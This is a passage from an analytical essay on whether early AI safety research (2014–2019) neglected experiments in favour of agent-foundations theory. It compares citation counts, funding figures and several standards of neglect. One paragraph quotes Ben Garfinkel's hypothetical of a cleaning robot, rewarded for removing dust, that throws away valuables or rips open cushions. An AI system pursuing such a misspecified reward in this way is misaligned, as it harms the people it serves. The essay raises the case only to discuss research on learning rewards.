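| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari with demonstrations and preferences | Empirical | NeurIPS, 2018 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | Learning a reward for following instructions | Empirical | ICLR, 2019 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Language models and preferences | Empirical | Preprint, 2019 |

Four of the five theoretical papers appeared at conferences, compared with three of the five empirical ones. Most of these papers are famous, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but they do show that AI conferences accepted theoretical safety work. However, only two of the theoretical papers, those on logical induction and reflective reasoning, clearly belong to agent foundations, and neither appeared at a machine-learning conference.

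Preprints were also normal at the companies. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two of OpenAI's main 2018 proposals as preprints, one on AI debate and one on using weak experts to train stronger systems. A preprint from a famous laboratory can reach machine-learning researchers without being presented at a conference, so formal publication is a poor guide to readership.

### The database's citation counts

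Riedel and Deibel recorded a citation count for nearly every paper in their database, mostly by running an automated tool on Google Scholar. They filled gaps by hand and corrected a couple of cases where the tool had confused two papers. Each count is a single total from around the database's release in December 2020. The tool did not record when the citations were made, so the totals do not show whether interest in a paper was growing or fading.

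They used these counts to list the most cited papers for each year from 2016 to 2020, but they strongly warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. They also warn that papers on the borderline of safety, such as those on self-driving cars or interpreting deep networks, have wider audiences and "can dominate the citation counts". They advise starting at the top of a list and skipping whatever seems too far from the safety of transformative AI.

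The 2019 list shows how much can depend on one borderline paper. The critic who complained about missing robustness papers in the comments under Riedel and Deibel's post pointed out that one of them, with Dan Hendrycks as first author, would have topped the list by a wide margin. It had four times as many citations as the Hendrycks paper that the database did include. The critic also thought that Hendrycks and another PhD student, Aditi Raghunathan, would be at or near the top in most years if the database included all their relevant work. (The critic had written a paper with Raghunathan and admitted to being biased.)

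Riedel and Deibel also charted each safety organisation's total citations for 2016–2020. They had to enlarge part of the chart to make the smaller totals readable, because the totals were so unequal. Excluding a borderline paper is harder with this chart than with the yearly lists, because the reader has to work out how much the paper contributed to each organisation's total.

The chart splits citations equally between organisations, as with credit for papers, and this can also be misleading. "Concrete Problems" had three authors at Google Brain and one each at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Google Brain and Stanford are not among the 17 organisations. OpenAI therefore receives all the paper's citations, although only one of the six authors worked there, unless the database also links the paper to a funder or to CHAI. For a heavily cited paper, this could noticeably change the comparison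 between organisations.

### What citation indexes miss

Much of the writing on agent foundations appeared as technical reports and forum posts, which are hard to track through a citation index. In a comment on the database, Riedel counted 358 web items, of which 161 were posts on three forums: 106 on the Alignment Forum, 38 on LessWrong and 17 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google Scholar does not collect citations for these posts. Riedel suggested using comments and upvotes instead, but those measure popularity with a forum's readers and can't be compared with academic citations.

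The index probably also misses citations in forum posts. If ten people wrote posts building on logical induction and one wrote a conference paper about it, the index might show one citation. This makes a theory with an active online following look almost unread. Experimental papers also lose forum citations, but they had many more potential citers at conferences.

A smaller problem arises when an index treats versions of the same work as separate works and divides their citations. Everitt and colleagues, for example, cite MIRI's agent foundations agenda with the dates 2014 and 2017, and Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical uncertainty from 2016 and 2017. Research that MIRI kept private from 2017 onwards could not attract citations.

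Even for conventional papers, citation counts can depend heavily on the index. Rankless' *Jan Leike*, a profile of one of the researchers behind the 2017 preferences paper, gives 7,200 citations for 70 papers in one place and 35 citations for 12 papers in another. The smaller citation count includes only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited, but this does not explain why 58 papers are missing. A 2020 count from one index could therefore differ from today's count in another by a factor of 200 without any change in the researcher's reputation.

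### How many people could cite a paper

An experimental paper can also collect more citations because more people work on machine learning than on AI safety. *Unintentional AI safety research* compares perhaps 400 people working full-time on existential risk from AI, including strategy, with the 15,920 different authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019 alone. The 400 is a later figure. In 2018 and 2019, there were probably only 50 to 100 full-time equivalents in technical safety.

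A result that everyone in a small field uses can easily have only a fifth as many citations as one that 1% of authors in a large field cite. Suppose that 15 theorists each write two solo papers a year, and that every paper cites logical induction. Logical induction then gets 30 citations a year. If one in a hundred NeurIPS authors writes a single paper citing a machine-learning method, that method gets about 159.

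People who study citations usually correct for differences between fields by dividing a paper's count by the average for its field. The right field is hard to choose for these papers. Garrabrant and colleagues filed their preprint on logical induction under artificial intelligence, two branches of logic and probability theory, so its adjusted count would depend on whether it was compared with the average AI paper or the average paper in mathematical logic. Ziegler and colleagues filed their preprint under language processing and machine learning.

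The average citation count for AI safety articles is also a poor standard for judging individual papers. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, puts the average at 45 citations for safety articles and 21 for all AI articles from 2017 to 2022. But it counts an estimated 31,270 safety articles, nearly 90 times as many as Riedel and Deibel's core collection, so it must include a lot of ordinary machine learning. Google's safety articles averaged 156 citations, which would be an unsuitable standard for a proof about ideal reasoners.

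Citation maps can exclude agent foundations from the start. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* looks for groups of papers connected by citations in robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It is useful for those subjects, but agent foundations is absent from its results because it was not one of the areas chosen.

### Citations after chatbots

The 2017 paper on learning from comparisons is now one of the best-known papers in AI safety. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it 15th among the most influential NIPS 2017 papers, based on citations in research papers and patents. The ranking dates from March 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. Other companies used similar methods for their own chatbots.

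Many of the people citing the paper today are therefore using or improving a commercial training method, and may have no interest in the safety problem that led Christiano and colleagues to develop it. Some of its early citations came from papers by Ibarz and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, which built on the method and shared authors with the original. Neither kind of citation is a good measure of how the wider field regarded the paper in 2018.

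The ranking of two papers can change. In a hypothetical example, one paper from the end of 2016 proves a theorem about agents, and another from the end of 2017 introduces a training method that companies later adopt.

| | Theorem | Training method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations by the end of 2020 | 240 | 200 |
| Citations by the end of 2026 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Citations in the first three years | 150 | 200 |

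The theorem paper had more citations in 2020, but by 2026 the training-method paper had twelve times as many. The theorem paper's early lead was misleading because it had been out a year longer. Over each paper's first three years, the training-method paper received more citations, but only by a third. This comparison is the fairest measure of early standing, and it requires an index that dates each citation. Counts from 2020 are still much better than current ones for judging the early field, because they were taken before chatbots made training from human feedback an industrial technique.

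### Low reach or a small audience

Agent foundations research probably had little reach among machine-learning researchers. Its papers seldom appeared at the conferences those researchers attended, and its topics had little to do with training networks. The same was not true of safety theory in general, because CHAI's mathematical papers and Orseau and Armstrong's proofs appeared at established AI conferences.

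Alternatively, citations may be the wrong test for work meant for a few specialists. MIRI's agent foundations agenda lists being "uncrowded" among the reasons for choosing its problems, and a researcher who picks problems that few others are studying should expect few citations, at least initially. Low counts are then weak evidence that the work was bad, but they don't suggest it was good, because bad papers also go uncited.

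A successful paper for a small audience should at least influence that audience. Everitt and colleagues' 2018 IJCAI survey provides some evidence of such influence. They call Garrabrant and colleagues' model of reasoning "impressive" and say it avoids the obstacles from Gödel's theorem that arise when agents reason about improved versions of themselves. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the survey, is a theorist, so its praise is weak evidence of what experimenters thought.

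The survey also traces problems from theory into experiments. It links work by Soares and colleagues on letting people correct an AI system to DeepMind's work on interruption. It also links MIRI's question of how an agent could keep its goals to the self-modification problem in DeepMind's gridworlds. An experimenter who takes up a theoretical problem might cite the original paper once, or cite a later paper that explains it better. Later researchers may then cite only the experiment, so the theory could shape a line of research while receiving few citations from it.

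In a related comment on the database, Riedel argued that citations can be used as a sign of a paper's importance to safety only if they are known to come from other safety papers. One could check this by coding each technical paper in the database as theoretical, empirical or mixed, then matching reference lists to see which papers cite each other. If empirical safety papers rarely cited theoretical ones, the complaint about reach would be much stronger, because it would no longer depend on the size of machine learning as a whole. This test would still miss influence through conversations and forum posts.

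Expert review is a better way to judge a paper's quality than citations. Open Philanthropy published three reviews of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, one from outside the organisation and two from inside. Reviewers who have read a paper closely can assess whether its proofs are correct and interesting, which citation counts don't measure. But three reviewers is a very small sample, and other specialists might have disagreed with them.

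### Citations and the division of effort

Citation counts are a very poor measure of how researchers divided their effort, because they depend on readers. Suppose ten teams each spend a year on one paper, and five of the papers are theoretical and five empirical. Nine papers get 20 citations each, and one empirical paper gets 500. Empirical work then has 85% of the citations (580 of 680), although it made up half the papers and half the effort.

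Judging by current citation counts, the early field seems to have been mostly empirical, but much of empirical work's apparent lead could come from a handful of papers that became useful to industry.

Citation data is more useful for finding papers that a list has missed, which someone can then read and classify. Publication databases can also show growth in research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that research activity had increased significantly from 2015 onwards, and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. But value alignment includes both Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proofs and Christiano and colleagues' experiments, so growth in that topic could come from either kind of work.

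## Whether neglect can be measured

Critics who say that the early field neglected experiments rarely name their standard, but at least four are possible:

| Standard | The field neglected experiments if | What one has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute amount | everyone together did fewer than the problem required | Which experiments were worth running and what they cost |
| Share | they received too small a part of safety effort | A budget coded by research type, and the right share |
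| Outside supply | it did less than the rest of the world would have done anyway | How much outside work was relevant |
| Marginal value | another dollar for experiments would have done more good than it did elsewhere | Which research helped, and how much |

The outside-supply standard is easy to misread because the safety field can do less work on a problem than outsiders either when it does very little or when outsiders do a lot. In the second case, the problem may be well covered, and a safety funder has less reason to pay for more experiments.

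### How much relevant work outsiders did

Mainstream AI research was far larger than the safety field. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to spend $194.9 million in 2016 on the division that covers AI. Earlier analysts had roughly assumed that a third of the division's money went to its Robust Intelligence programme, which would give the programme about $65 million. Investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups that year. Farquhar estimated spending on technical safety research at $4.66 million.

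Very little mainstream AI funding was meant to make advanced AI safe, but some of it may have helped. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech argued that academics working on neighbouring problems contributed about as much to safety as the safety community did, to within a factor of ten or so. He argued that making AI more capable overlaps with making current systems safe, since a system that breaks on noisy input is both unsafe and not very useful, and that making current systems safe overlaps with making advanced ones safe. Universities employ so many AI researchers that even small overlaps could add up to a large contribution.

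Leech's formula for the relevant fraction of academic AI research can be written as

relevant fraction = L × (S + C × O),

where S is the fraction of research on short-term safety, C is the fraction on capabilities, O is the part of the capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and L is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 5%, C is 80%, O is 5% and L is 10%. The relevant fraction is then 0.9%, or 756 of the 84,000 academics in Leech's lower count. He assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of about 150 researchers. The safety field had perhaps 50 to 100 full-time technical researchers in 2018 and 2019. If L is 1% instead of 10%, the 150 falls to 15. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much work on current systems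 helps with advanced ones, so the formula can't settle it.

Several readers thought the 80% discount was too small. One guessed that the safety community had done about 70% of the work by value, because the core problems need people who are trying to solve them. If the community had 60 researchers, everyone else would have contributed the equivalent of 26, which implies a discount of about 97% on the 756 academics. Another reader was unsure whether working without advanced AI in mind makes research 10% less useful or 98% less, which would make the 756 academics equivalent to 680 researchers or 15.

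A third reader found it odd to call a problem well covered because a large neighbouring field exists. Many academics study animals, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added that most causes get some indirect help, so this help affects a comparison only if one cause gets more of it than another. Similarly, outside work weakens the complaint about experiments only if outsiders supplied more useful experiments than useful theory. They probably did, though Leech's examples of academic contributions include two theories of ideal agents: AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfectly general agent, and the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement.

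Paper counts give a better idea of when the outside work arrived. In CSET's study of citation clusters, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya found 6,154 papers in clusters on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, grow slowly from 2015 and grow rapidly from around 2017. Anyone dividing up a safety budget in 2016 would therefore have had to predict most of this growth. Research on attacking learning systems is older than these clusters suggest, however. Writing in 2018, Biggio and Roli reject 2014 as its start date and report more than 150 preprints on the subject in the previous two years.

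Outsiders also favoured some problems much more than others. Toner and Acharya found that most robustness work was on adversarial examples, and they suggest that the prestige of that topic may have left related problems neglected. Much of the reward-learning work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed most to growth up to 2019, while reward hacking and letting people interrupt a system received less attention. They note that some organisations were not publishing, which may explain part of the gap. But the world as a whole seems more likely to have neglected experiments on reward hacking than experiments on image classifiers.

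The amount of outside safety research depends greatly on how safety is defined. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a language model sorted every paper from three large machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. It labelled nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as AI safety, and four of those had no ties to a safety organisation or funder. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports around 1,800 safety articles for 2017 alone, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition behind those data "very broad" and warns of false positives. The conference count probably misses some safety papers, since it relies on titles and abstracts.

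### Three standards applied to 2016

Coding the FLI projects by research type puts safety funders' 2016 spending on experiments at $1.85 million, or $2.49 million if all the mixed work is counted as empirical.

An absolute standard for neglect could assume that each of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" needed a team of three, which would cost $4.5 million a year at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per researcher. A relative standard could assume that experiments should have received half of technical spending. Both standards are arbitrary, but any others would also need to be justified.

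The estimates of outside supply use the NSF's $65 million and Leech's 80% discount. The next table shows the results, in millions of dollars, if 5% or 25% of the NSF's money paid for relevant experiments.

| | 5% relevant | 25% relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments paid for by safety funders | 1.85–2.49 | 1.85–2.49 |
| Outside experiments, after the discount | 0.65 | 3.25 |
| Total | 2.50–3.14 | 5.10–5.74 |
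| Neglected by absolute amount (total below 4.5)? | Yes | No |
| Neglected by share (below half of safety spending)? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neglected by outside supply (less than outsiders)? | No | Yes |

The answer in each column differs under each of the three standards. The answers for absolute amount and outside supply also switch places between the columns, because more work by outsiders reduces the shortage but makes the safety field look worse by comparison. Someone who cites a huge academic literature on robustness could be arguing either that the safety field ignored an important subject or that it could safely leave the subject to others.

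If both corrections to the DeepMind estimate are right, experiments received only 24–40% of technical spending, and the answer under the share standard is "yes" in both columns. The total in the right-hand column then falls to $4.25–4.89 million, so it is unclear whether there was an absolute shortage.

The absolute standard is also a weak criticism of the field's priorities, because nearly everything in a field this small receives less than somebody could reasonably ask for. Theory, for example, received between $2.2 million and $2.8 million that year, so it too would fail a $4.5 million standard.

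### Why marginal value needs a judgement

Marginal value is the most important standard for a funder, because it determines where the next dollar should go. Budgets can't be used to measure it, since they record only how much people spent on research.

Suppose another $1 million of experiments would produce 10 units of benefit if advanced AI comes from deep learning and 1 unit if it doesn't, while another $1 million of theory would produce 3 units in the first case and 8 in the second. Someone who gives deep learning an 80% chance would expect 8.2 units from the experiments and 4.0 from the theory. Someone who gives it a 20% chance would expect 2.8 and 7.0. The two could agree on every line of Farquhar's spreadsheet and still disagree about which kind of research the field neglected.

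People might also disagree about whether one kind of research can replace the other. A reader of Leech's post pointed out that neglecting an area does little harm if another area can substitute for it, but a lot if success requires both. If a funder divides $4 million between theory and experiments, and the two are substitutes, so that the value of the research is the sum of the amounts spent, every split is equally valuable. If both are necessary, and the value is, say, the product of the amounts, an even split gives 2 × 2 = 4, while giving experiments only $1 million gives 3 × 1 = 3, a quarter less.

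In hindsight, deep learning produced the most capable systems, which supports the experimenters' bet. But this doesn't show what an extra dollar would have achieved in 2016. Learning from people's comparisons proved extremely useful, yet a second team working on it might have found something new or only repeated the first team's results.

People also disagree about whether some of the useful results made the world safer. Ben Garfinkel, quoted by another reader in the same discussion, gives the example of a cleaning robot with a reward for removing dust. It might throw away valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want to use such a robot until someone found a better way to give it goals, so research on learning rewards makes AI both safer and more capable. Garfinkel saw this as good news, since it gives companies a strong incentive to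 do the research. Someone who thinks faster progress in AI is dangerous might count part of the same result as a harm.

### The case that the field neglected experiments

The case that empirical work was neglected is strongest for 2014 and 2015. In 2014, MIRI's work on ideal agents accounted for the whole technical budget. The empirical share in 2015 was about 30% on Farquhar's figures and perhaps as low as 11%.

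Researchers could already have run useful experiments by 2014. TAMER, a method for training an agent with human feedback, dates from 2009. In 2014, a paper that Toner and Acharya describe as one of the first on adversarial examples showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier label a school bus and a fluffy white dog as ostriches. Neither MIRI nor FHI is known to have funded similar work that year.

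The attention given to ideal agents may have mattered as much as the money. If people in the community mostly talked about decision theory and agent foundations, as Ngo remembers, a student who wanted to run experiments would have had few people to ask for advice. Until "Concrete Problems" appeared in mid-2016, the student would also have had no widely known list of experiments to start from. Later researchers could have built on good early experiments, so a two-year delay could have done more harm than one would guess from the small budgets.

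But there was little money to redirect. An even split of the $0.95 million in 2014 would have given experiments $475,000, enough for about one and a half researchers at company rates. It would also have cut MIRI's budget in half.

### The case that it did not

From 2016 the complaint is much harder to support. With the FLI projects coded, half of that year's increase in technical spending went to experiments and less than a quarter to theory, and the rest was mixed. (Correcting the DeepMind estimate would make the growth in experiments smaller.)

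The other part of this case is that MIRI was doing theory that nobody else would do. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems reliable. One of Leech's readers, deploying AI in hospital radiology clinics, described having to build extra models to check that a scan showed the right part of the body and was the right way up. No company had a similar reason to work out how an agent could trust its successor. A donor who expected industry to pay for reliability could sensibly have funded the theory instead.

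Later conference papers fit this prediction fairly well. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety rises from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers of the three-conference count could check had ties to a safety organisation or funder, though they think their search misses about a tenth of affiliations. Agent foundations accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Outsiders did take up safety experiments in large numbers, and they mostly left agent foundations alone. (These counts omit forum posts.)

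However, outsiders might not have done this work without earlier safety research. Some of them came to safety through methods that safety researchers had developed, such as training with human feedback. Safety funding may also have influenced government funders. Open Philanthropy reports that Stuart Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. It also thought that DARPA's programme on explainable AI might be related to the interest around FLI's competition, but had no specific evidence for this. If early safety work drew some outsiders in, their later output overstates how much they would have done without it.

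Outsiders may also have run the wrong experiments. The same reader who worked in radiology thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems did very little to show how the systems work inside. Even if nobody else would do a piece of research, that is a reason to fund it only if the research is worth doing. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations research was worth doing.

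### How far one hire or one grant moves the shares

A sceptic could object that percentages mean little in a field of a few million dollars. If the technical budget is B and the empirical share is s, hiring one more experimenter at a cost of h raises the share by

h × (1 − s) / (B + h).

The next table shows the effect of one extra researcher at $300,000. The 2019 row assumes that the companies spent $5 million on safety experiments, which is a guess.

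| Year | Technical spending | Empirical share | One more experimenter | One more theorist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.95m | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 2015 | $2.35m | 30% | 38% | 26% |
| 2016 | $4.66m | 40–53% | 43–56% | 37–50% |
| 2019 | $14.95m | 41–60% | 42–61% | 40–59% |

In 2014, the field had no recorded experiments, and hiring one person to run them could have raised their share of technical spending to nearly a quarter. By 2019, the same hire would have changed that share by about one percentage point.

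Grants can have much larger effects. If MIRI's later grant of $1.25 million a year had arrived in 2016, the range for that year would have been 31–42% instead of 40–53%, and theory would have been clearly ahead. The $30 million for OpenAI could have moved the share much further in the other direction. One decision about what to include can matter just as much. In early 2017, Farquhar mentioned in the post CEA published that the MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre with unspecified plans. That is more than the combined $20.7 million he estimated for the whole safety field from 2014 to 2017.

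A difference of five or ten percentage points is not worth arguing about, because it could reflect one person's choice of employer and is weak evidence of what the field as a whole preferred. But the figures are estimates of nearly all AI safety funding, not a sample of it, so a large difference means that funding really was uneven, even if only a few people caused it.

A better check is how many hires would have reversed the result. In 2016, experiments were either about $0.3 million ahead of theory or about $1 million behind, depending on how the mixed work is counted, so one to three hires could have reversed the order. In 2015, experiments were $0.95 million behind, the cost of a little more than three researchers. If OpenAI's doubtful half-researcher is left out and Orseau is counted as a theorist, the gap was $1.7 million, or nearly six researchers. The companies had the equivalent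 of two or three safety researchers that year, so they would have had to more than double their teams to match MIRI.
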